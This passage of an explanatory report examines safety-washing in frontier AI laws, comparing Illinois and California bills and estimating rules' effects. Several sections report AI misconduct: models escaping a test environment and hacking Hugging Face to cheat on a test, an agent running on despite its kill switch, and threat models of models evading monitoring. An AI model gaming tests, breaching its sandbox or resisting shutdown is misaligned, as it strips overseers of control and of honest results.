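# Safety-washing in AI regulation: rules that claim to reduce catastrophic risk and do not

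## Where the term comes from and what frontier AI rules require

Safety-washing means presenting a product, practice or rule as protective when it does little or nothing to reduce the danger its promoters name. Critics first used the term against companies and now also apply it to legislation on frontier AI, the most capable models, which only a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the money and computing power to train. The danger at issue in this legislation is catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI system contributes to mass death or comparable damage. A safety-washed rule leaves that risk roughly unchanged, or raises it, while the legislators who voted for it believe they have dealt with the problem.

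Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. Despite its title, the bill's central provision shields frontier AI developers from lawsuits over "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, where a frontier model helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or did something that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model.

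The developer writes that protocol itself. The protocol need only summarize, at a high level, the tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, including "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take" at each threshold, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The bill sets no maximum level of risk for a model. A developer must publish only if it wants the shield, so one willing to face ordinary lawsuits could skip publication.

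In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, so a test of intent or recklessness sets a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also opposed the bill.

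OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting the technology reach people and businesses. That claim has some merit, since the liability shield would give a developer that publishes nothing a reason to start, and to follow what it had published. OpenAI later narrowed its support. In written testimony that Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) reproduced in May, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer said that OpenAI did not support the liability safe harbour, had been silent on that provision, and had testified for the bill because it would help state rules converge with emerging national standards. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Nobody has seen the bill operate, so any judgement of its effect rests on its text and on how one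 expects companies to act when they no longer have to pay for a disaster.

### History of the term

The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined with hotel bathroom notices in mind. The notices ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also lowers the hotel's laundry bill. Adam Scholl proposed "safetywashing" in 2022 as a name for a similar practice he thought he was starting to see in AI. He illustrated the idea with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron, he wrote, spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, was attracting money and attention, and Scholl expected more and more people to pass off their projects as alignment work. He cited a start-up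 that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence".

Scholl acknowledged that his Chevron figures came from a book hostile to the company and might be misleading. He also granted that greenwashing often does some good, and guessed that the towel notices have a mildly positive effect. Promoters of a law can likewise oversell it even if it helps a little.

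Scholl was not the first to use the word. Someone who had worked in AI ethics told him that "safety-washing" was already common in that community in 2018, mostly in Twitter conversations, which may explain why it left so little trace in print. A year after Scholl's definition, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) gave the fullest early one, which was misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when this is untrue. Vaintrob's examples were that a company might choose whichever theory of safety suits it, use "safety" to mean that its chatbot is polite, or show journalists a safety team that has no power. The harms on Vaintrob's list include a false sense of security, which leads people to neglect other precautions, and a weaker incentive to improve safety, because a company that already has a reputation for safety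 gains less by doing the work to deserve it.

One early reader objected that the analogy with greenwashing fails because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI company is. The reader also warned that people could easily use the term to attack anyone who favours a different approach. This objection has become more serious as people have applied the term to more targets.

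Critics began applying the term to policy closer to government quite early. When Anthropic and others published responsible scaling policies, which state what safeguards a company will adopt as its models grow more capable, some critics called them safety-washing, partly because supporters were offering them as a basis for regulation. In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, and AlgoSoc (2023) described the resulting policy discussion as "an effort of 'safety washing'". AlgoSoc objected to the whole agenda of regulating "frontier models", whose assumptions it considered faulty and dangerous, whereas other critics accept the agenda but find the rules too weak. Among researchers, the 2024 paper *Safetywashing* applied the word to benchmarks, the standard tests used to measure the field's progress. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) dealt more directly with law,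 describing companies that deploy ostensibly protective technologies and thereby steer oversight towards voluntary standards that industry controls.

By the autumn of 2026, the charge extended to the text of bills. Anthropic had circulated a draft federal law among a few congressional offices, and it leaked. The draft combined transparency duties with preemption, which would displace state laws on the same subject. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded, "It is not obvious this makes us safer than doing nothing". He made the accusation without using the term "safety-washing". Charlie Bullock, whom he quoted, called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker in key ways than one already before Congress. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz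 reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law, and that the company still held that Congress should override state AI safety law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the preemption language.

### Routes to catastrophe

The same draft illustrates what legislators are trying to prevent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would let the government block a model that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a developer's loss of control over its own system.

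An AI model could contribute to a biological attack by supplying expertise. Many people can obtain laboratory equipment, but far fewer know how to produce a dangerous pathogen or can work out why an attempt failed. A model that answered such questions correctly would allow more people to attempt an attack. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse, filtering conversations, and protecting the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals.

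A model skilled with software can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it. An operator can run many copies of the model to attack thousands of targets at once. Damage on the scale described in the bills would probably come from attacking something many lives depend on, such as a power grid or a hospital network. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so it is harder to withhold than knowledge of pathogens.

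Loss of control occurs when a system pursues an aim in a way its developer did not authorise, and the developer fails to notice or cannot stop it. No human needs to act maliciously. Small versions have already happened. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Separately, an OpenAI agent kept running despite its "kill switch" until staff intervened by hand. Neither event came close to the thresholds in the bills. But the Hugging Face attack began during a test, so a rule that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would have applied too late.

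### What the rules make developers do

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, goes further than most by adding outside audits. SoylentNews reported that Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, said the law's requirements mirror testing that leading companies already do voluntarily, and that it is important because it sets a baseline for every leading developer. Any of these requirements lowers risk only if it makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done, or keep doing something it would otherwise have dropped.

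A safety rule's effect also depends on which companies it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make a general-purpose system, and specialist firms adapt the system for particular uses. In the model, a weak standard that bound only the specialists could backfire. A stronger standard on both groups worked as a commitment device and made the product safer and better than it would have been with no rule. The paper does not test the model on an actual law, but it shows how a safety rule could unintentionally leave people worse off.

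The most common tool is the published **safety framework**, a company's own document on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether they do. A framework reduces risk only if it commits the company in advance to something costly, such as keeping a model off the market until a particular safeguard works, and if the people who run the tests can delay a launch that the sales department wants.

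**Pre-release testing** looks for dangerous abilities before customers get the model. Evaluators might measure how much it helps a novice with laboratory work, or let it attack a practice network. The tests provide information, which reduces risk when a bad result delays the release or forces the company to build stronger safeguards. The timing of assessments also matters. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

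**Incident reports** reach the authorities after something has gone wrong. SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if there may be an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm. Reporting may help prevent later incidents, since the developer can trace and repair the cause and officials can warn other companies. But developers can only report incidents they notice, so the rule depends on how closely they monitor their models.

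SB 315 also requires the largest developers to undergo **annual independent audits** of their compliance with the law and publish redacted reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. An audit reduces risk when the auditor sees test records and speaks to staff, knows enough to spot what is missing, and can get it corrected. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill, doubted that auditors would know enough and warned that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

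The bill also strengthens **whistleblower protection**. Engineers usually learn of a danger before any official does. The protection matters mainly because it makes burying an alarming test result riskier for managers, who know that the person who ran the test can take it to the state and keep her job. That risk stays fairly low if the state has nobody who can understand the result.

**Liability** makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to spend on prevention without officials having to tell them how. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because the damage may exceed everything the company owns, and any harm beyond that point doesn't increase what it pays. SB 315 creates no right for private parties to sue and relies on civil penalties instead.

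Finally, a government may have the **power to block** a model. Every other tool leaves the last decision with the developer. The US government has so far improvised. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced a bill on the subject in July 2026, complained that the Commerce Department had "embarrassingly" fallen back on an export law to hold up Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over their hacking abilities, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, an outside evaluator who saw a catastrophe coming would have to alert Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. No other federal body could order a halt. Such a power reduces risk if the evidence arrives before the model does damage and if officials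 are willing to block a model whose developer is making a lot of money. To avoid depending on either condition, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, whatever its developer had published, tested or reported.

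## When a rule counts as safety-washing

A rule on frontier AI is safety-washing if it meets three conditions. Someone promotes it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. It reduces that risk little or not at all compared with what would have happened without the rule. And the gap between the claim and the effect leads legislators, voters or officials to believe that the danger has fallen more than it has.

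The claim that a rule reduces catastrophic risk is usually the easiest part to establish, because promoters make it in public, in a bill's title, in testimony or at a signing ceremony. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with international approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and risk mitigation, which CSIS describes as measures "to prevent or reduce catastrophic outcomes". Disclosure and assessment produce information, so a promoter who presents them as prevention needs to explain who will act on that information.

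Rules about other harms usually don't claim to reduce catastrophic risk. A law against biased hiring software, or one that protects children from sexual conversations with chatbots, may do nothing about engineered pathogens, and that is not a flaw. It becomes safety-washing only if someone presents it as protection from catastrophe, for instance if a governor signs the child-safety bill and announces that the state has now dealt with the dangers of advanced AI. This is easy to do by accident, because researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely sincerely use the word "safety" for work on present harms.

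The baseline includes what companies already do voluntarily, what other laws require, and what legislators would have passed instead. Suppose five developers all test whether their models can help users with pathogens, and would continue without a law. All five would comply with a law requiring the test, but the law would change nothing. If two were about to drop the test to save time, the same law would have an effect. If Illinois's SB 315 mirrors what leading companies already do, as Anthropic says, its value depends on the companies that would otherwise have lagged or backslid.

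There is no natural cut-off for "little". If a rule cuts risk by a third and its sponsors say it solves the problem, they are overselling it, and the overconfidence may do damage. But calling the rule safety-washing would stretch the term.

The gap between what a rule claims and what it does also has to mislead someone. Illinois's SB 3444, the liability-shield bill, met open opposition and stalled in the Senate. Whatever individual senators believed, it probably reassured few people, so it is better described as an attempt at safety-washing. Any ineffective rule wastes time and paper, but one that people believe in can also lead them to drop other precautions.

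### Whether intent matters

Suppose a legislator sincerely fears AI-assisted biological attacks and writes a bill to stop them, but the bill only requires each developer to publish a statement about how seriously it takes the threat. On the definition above, her bill is safety-washing if her colleagues believe in it. Suppose another legislator cares only about re-election and takes up a bill because it polls well. If that bill happens to force developers to protect their models' weights against theft, and the protection works, it is not safety-washing.

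This sounds unfair to her, because "washing" suggests deliberate deception. The complaint has some support in how academics use the parent term, greenwashing. Bowen (2014), in *After greenwashing*, observed that their definition had narrowed over twenty years towards deliberate conduct. One could likewise reserve "safety-washing" for people who know that their rule does not reduce catastrophic risk.

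Outsiders can rarely prove motives, and a company's lobbyists, safety staff and chief executive may have different ones. A definition of safety-washing that required proof of deceit would mostly protect skilled deceivers. Sincere promoters may also mislead more effectively. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued that misleading political symbols need not be deliberate deceptions, and that the most powerful ones come from people who believe in them. Edelman (1973) wrote in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that officials are themselves eager to be reassured.

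*Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a paper on corporate climate pledges, separates three ways of telling an empty pledge from a real one: by the firm's motives (intent), by how deeply it changes its operations (effort), and by whether its environmental performance improves (results). The definition of safety-washing used here is based on results. But results are hard to observe for catastrophes, because most years will pass without one whatever the law requires. The available evidence is therefore mostly about effort, such as whether a developer hired security staff or delayed a launch because of the rule.

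Intent still matters for assigning blame and for predicting what a promoter will do next. A sincere legislator who learns that her bill requires only a statement should want to amend it. A promoter who concedes the point in private but keeps telling the public that the bill reduces catastrophic risk is lying from then on. Accusing a person of safety-washing, unlike applying the term to a rule, therefore requires evidence of what that person knew.

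### Related notions

Edelman wrote about **symbolic legislation**, most fully in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he had distinguished between groups that want resources from a law and groups that want a symbol that someone has suppressed a threat to them. Small organised groups tend to get the resources, while the large unorganised public tends to get the symbol. He thought that this reassurance helped the organised groups. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010), Edelman argued that antitrust and banking statutes let those groups take more than they could have taken without any statute. He also gave the example of anti-pollution laws, whose passage felt like a victory to people worried about ecological catastrophe, though it was often far from clear that anyone would supply the money or the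 will to enforce them against influential polluters.

Edelman did not think all policy was symbolic. People who ask for a traffic light, for example, know whether they got one. Policy becomes symbolic where the facts are ambiguous and many people are anxious. AI catastrophe fits that description closely, since nobody can see an attack that a law prevented. Safety-washing is narrower than symbolic legislation because it requires a claim about catastrophic risk. It can also occur without any organised group profiting.

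Kling applied the theory to Elizabeth Warren and the consumer finance agency that Congress had just created. He expected the agency to comfort the public while banks did as well as before. One reader asked why, if so, financial interests were fighting Warren, and another suggested that they might only be pretending to. An AI company's opposition to a bill can also be read as either real or pretended, so the opposition alone is weak evidence of whether the bill is safety-washing.

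**Security theatre** means measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *Entries Tagged "security theater"* that he coined the term in 2003. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of the National Guard troops stationed in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This kind of theatre does not need a law or a stated claim, because seeing the soldiers is enough to make people feel safer.

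Schneier has also defended some security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes hospital ankle tags that set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of the maternity ward. Kidnappers had taken about 233 infants in the United States in 22 years, out of roughly 4 million births a year, so a baby's risk was 1 in 375,000. The tags mostly calmed parents whose fear exceeded the danger, and Schneier thought that was a fair use of them. Someone who considers AI catastrophe extremely unlikely could defend an AI law that reassures people without reducing risk in the same way. The law's promoters can't easily use this defence, because they argued for the law by saying that the danger was serious.

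**Cosmetic compliance** is pretence by companies. American courts and regulators are often more lenient towards an organisation that can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. Under the federal Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, for example, a convicted company can get a lighter sentence for having one, and failing to prevent the crime does not in itself prove the programme ineffective. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that companies can easily mimic the outward signs of a working programme, that courts struggle to tell the difference, and that growing evidence suggested the programmes did not deter misconduct. She accepted that most managers were probably sincere, but even they had to buy costly programmes because the law treated companies without one so harshly.

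Sociologists who follow Lauren Edelman use the term "symbolic compliance", which *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) defines as adopting structures and documents that satisfy regulators without materially changing practice. Companies can respond this way even to a sound rule, such as a ban on fraud or discrimination. A rule becomes safety-washing when it rewards symbolic compliance and its promoters present the result as protection. SB 3444 comes close to this because it shields developers that follow their own protocols.

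**Ethics-washing** is the closest concept to safety-washing in AI policy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses the term for companies that engage in ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent binding law, and he said that governments sometimes do the same. In 2019 a group of 52 experts wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. According to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, 26 came from companies or their lobbying associations and four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as the scoring of citizens. Industry members successfully pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. By March, no non-negotiable red lines remained, according to a slide in Metzinger's *AI at the service of society* (2019).

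The episode was less one-sided than the label "ethics washing" suggests. The group also dropped a passage on long-term risks, including systems that become independent of their makers, after an ethicist and a philosopher threatened to leave if it stayed. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, an opinion piece excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. Ethics-washing uses voluntary principles to avoid legislation, whereas this report is about laws that do pass and what they accomplish.

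**Regulatory capture** occurs when an agency serves the companies it regulates. Edelman's example was the state commissions that set gas and electricity prices. According to him, decades of studies had concluded that the commissions became captives of the companies they regulated and supplied justifications for the price rises those companies wanted. Capture can make a strong statute ineffective. But safety-washing can also occur without capture, when an honest and independent agency faithfully enforces a statute that requires almost nothing.

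An **honest failure** is a rule that fails without misleading people. Suppose legislators had written a rule that took effect when a model went on sale, said openly that they were assuming the danger began at that point, and amended the rule after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Their first rule would have failed, but they would not have misled anyone for long. If they had kept repeating their original assurances after the attack, the rule would count as safety-washing.

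A **modest rule described honestly**, such as California's SB 53, also escapes the charge. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* said plainly that the bill imposed only transparency requirements, and contrasted it with the earlier SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed and which would have required shutdown controls and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* called the law "a pretty great step" and expressed hope that later legislation would build on it. Readers of either account knew roughly what the law would do. The same text could still become safety-washing if Congress copied it word for word, displaced stronger state laws and announced that the country was now protected, because both the claim and the baseline would have changed.

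### Calculating a rule's effect

A rough calculation shows how a sensible-looking rule can come to almost nothing. Its direct effect is the product of four numbers:

*direct relative reduction = share of risk on the route addressed × share of actors covered × compliance × effectiveness of the safeguard*

The first number is the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from the danger in question, such as biological attacks. "Actors covered" must mean the share of that danger's risk that comes from the developers the law binds. A law that binds nine out of ten developers might cover only half of that risk if the tenth is careless. Compliance is the fraction of the covered risk for which developers do what the law requires. Effectiveness is how much the required safeguard lowers the risk when developers comply, compared with what they would have done anyway.

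Air-pollution officials make a similar adjustment. The NEC, which gathers emissions data for American air-quality modelling, asks agencies for the percentage by which a control reduces a pollutant, adjusted where necessary for "rule effectiveness" and "rule penetration". These corrections allow for imperfect compliance and for rules that cover only part of a state. According to a paper held by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), South Carolina's air staff thought the agency's guidance on rule effectiveness inflated emissions estimates indiscriminately. The state asked staff at each facility to estimate how often their equipment ran below its design efficiency.

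Now take some invented figures for an AI rule. It addresses a route that carries 20% of catastrophic risk, covers half the actors on that route, achieves 80% compliance, and requires a safeguard that lowers the risk by a tenth:

*0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8% of the risk*

Because the factors are multiplied together, raising a low one can help much more than raising one that is already high. Perfect compliance would raise the reduction only from 0.8% to 1%, while a safeguard that worked half the time instead of a tenth of the time would raise it to 4%. If any factor is zero, the reduction is zero. The effectiveness figure should also allow for attackers changing their methods. Schneier argues that screening shoes and liquids at airports achieves little if the next bomber hides a solid explosive somewhere else. Similarly, an attacker blocked by one model can try another that the law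 doesn't cover.

A rule can also change the chance that a stronger law passes later. Suppose, still with invented figures, that the later law would cut catastrophic risk by 20%. If the weak rule leads legislators to think they have finished, and so lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20%, or 1%. The rule's direct gain of 0.8% reduces this to a net loss of 0.2%. If the rule instead gives officials experience and allies, and so raises the chance by 5 points, the net gain is 1.8%. The rule breaks even when it lowers the chance by 4 points.

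This arithmetic leaves out any overlap between the two laws. It also leaves out the further loss if a developer or investor trusts the weak rule and cuts back on other precautions.

A rule that reduces risk by a small percentage can still be worthwhile. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The invented rule would cut the risk on this one route by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%. Four per cent of the extra 1.2 percentage points is about 0.05 points, or 48 expected deaths avoided a year. A legislature might reasonably accept some paperwork for that, but it would be wrong to tell voters that the paperwork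 had made them safe.

### The objection from disagreement

Nobody can measure most of these quantities, and experts do not agree on what would make a powerful AI system safe. One honest analyst of a bill on biological weapons might therefore believe that biology accounts for 2% of the danger, and another that it accounts for 80%. If they agree on the other figures, the first gets a reduction of 0.08% and the second gets 3.2%, forty times as much. The first calls the bill safety-washing and the second calls it a useful start, though they read it the same way and disagree only about AI. On this view, listeners learn from the charge what the critic already believed, and nothing about the rule. AlgoSoc's use of the term in 2023 against the whole agenda of regulating frontier models is open to this complaint.

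Much of the objection is right, and forecasting answers only part of it. People can at least estimate the risk from some routes to catastrophe and see what changes those estimates. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that when the same research team asked experts about mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders together with safeguards on AI models, their forecasts fell back close to the original baseline. This is some evidence that strong measures would work, but little evidence that a law requiring only transparency would.

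Forecasters' disagreement about risk can also shrink. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps people with laboratory work. Once forecasters had seen the results and one another's predictions, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably. They also said they would expect roughly double the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that models made people five times as successful. But forecasters who have read each other's answers may converge on a mistake. The specialists in biosecurity and virology had also predicted the trial's results less accurately than superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, which is a reason to be careful with expert estimates of the risk itself. And a laboratory trial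 can't measure how likely developers are to lose control of a system.

Critics can establish a lot about a rule without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, starting with what the text requires companies to do. ARI pointed out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a developer's commitments. A company could in effect publish a framework saying that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk is unimportant. This does not prove that the law has no effect, since a company might be embarrassed to publish such a framework. In a discussion under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a defender argued that the law probably requires companies to say fairly detailed things, and that penalties for false statements made in bad faith then do some good, though this depends on how the state implements the law. ARI and the defender could both be right, and later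 frameworks will show whether companies committed to anything burdensome.

Critics can also judge a rule by its promoter's own beliefs. If a senator says the worst danger is a system escaping during training, but her bill applies only once a system is released to the public, the bill fails by her own account. This test is the best reply to the objection because it doesn't depend on the critic's prior view of AI. It works equally well on companies, most of which have published their opinions about what could go wrong.

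Comparing two versions of a bill takes fewer assumptions than judging either one alone. If the versions differ only in that one includes a power to stop a dangerous release, that version should have at least as much direct effect as the other, even if nobody can say how much the power adds. A critic can also ask developers what they changed because of a law, and check the answer against staffing, test records and launch dates.

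A rule with a loophole can still reduce risk. Schneier once described how easily he could fake a Covid test result for an airline, but he still expected such flawed measures to help end the pandemic. A safeguard that a determined expert can evade may stop many less capable people, so a critic who finds a loophole still has to say who would be able to use it.

The effect on later legislation is much harder to judge, because neither the text of a rule nor what its sponsor claims to believe shows whether the rule will satisfy the legislature or encourage it to go further. With the invented figures above, whether the rule comes out as helpful or harmful depends on that one political forecast, and a critic who calls a rule worse than nothing on these grounds should say so.

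## Rules whose scope misses the danger

A weak rule's effect on later legislation is hard to forecast, but anyone who has the text can check what the rule covers. A reader can take one route to catastrophe, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and list the stages at which someone could interrupt it: training, internal use by the company's staff, testing, release, and after release. The reader can then find when the rule's duties begin and who must carry them out. If the duties begin after the last stage at which anyone could have stopped the danger, the rule can only help with later cases.

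A safeguard that is ready on release day may come early enough to stop someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen, because that person normally needs access to the model, unless thieves have already copied the weights. The safeguard comes too late if the model escapes during a test before release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good test case for whether a rule's scope misses the danger. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, and later that year the state had to decide whether the law covered a real event.

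### What SB 53 covers

The law's reach depends mostly on its definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about four months to perform that many. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

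Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law and owe no penalty under it.

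Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Read literally, this leaves out a criminal gang that closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid, because the attack would have human oversight. Such an attack is one of the likelier ways for AI to contribute to a disaster.

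For the dangers that the definition does include, SB 53's duties vary by stage.

| Stage | How a catastrophe might begin | What SB 53 requires of a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thieves copy the unfinished model's weights | A published framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights. No assessment or approval before training starts |
| Internal use | Agents working for the company evade its monitoring | A framework that covers this risk, and regular summaries of risk assessments to the state |
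| Testing | A model gets out of the test environment | A framework that describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities. No standard for containing the test |
| Release | A user gains help with a weapon | A transparency report, on or before release day. No power to stop the release |
| After release | Agents cause damage that nobody directed | Incident reports, in most cases only after someone has died or been hurt |

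The law covers more of what happens inside companies than its title suggests. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must follow that framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The statute doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test counts.

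Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer can be fined at most $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for any bigger company. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. No provision lets an official halt training, a test or a release.

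### What California dropped with SB 1047

Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 53, had already got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to developers before they trained a model. It would have required shutdown controls, protection against theft and a written safety protocol, and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. It would also have required outside audits, which SB 53 dropped, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The digest at LegiPlex describes a provision for regulations that a state board would approve, so officials could have updated parts of the scheme without new legislation.

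SB 1047 would also have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Its definition of critical harm was about as demanding as SB 53's definition of catastrophe, but SB 53 usually requires a report only after an injury.

Technology companies fought SB 1047, and so, unusually for a state bill, did eight of California's members of Congress. Critics objected to its "heavy-handed mandates", in the words of Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In his veto message, Newsom argued instead that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is close to an accusation of safety-washing.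 A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold.

His worry about small models was reasonable. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models, run locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

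The best argument for the narrower law, SB 53, is that a legislature has good reason not to mandate safeguards before it knows which ones work. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and that SB 53 was an attempt to write those into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without freezing an economically important technology. The narrower bill also passed comfortably, by 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly.

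Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 itself became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Both accounts can be true, since companies may lobby for a sensible policy for selfish reasons. But the argument from evidence works only if the law actually collects evidence, so the definition of a reportable incident matters more than it appears to.

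### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, with reduced guardrails in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out to the internet without human direction and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find secret information that would let them cheat on the test. OpenAI said they went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Nobody has reported any physical injury.

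*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute lists four types of critical safety incident, and each is worth checking against the attack.

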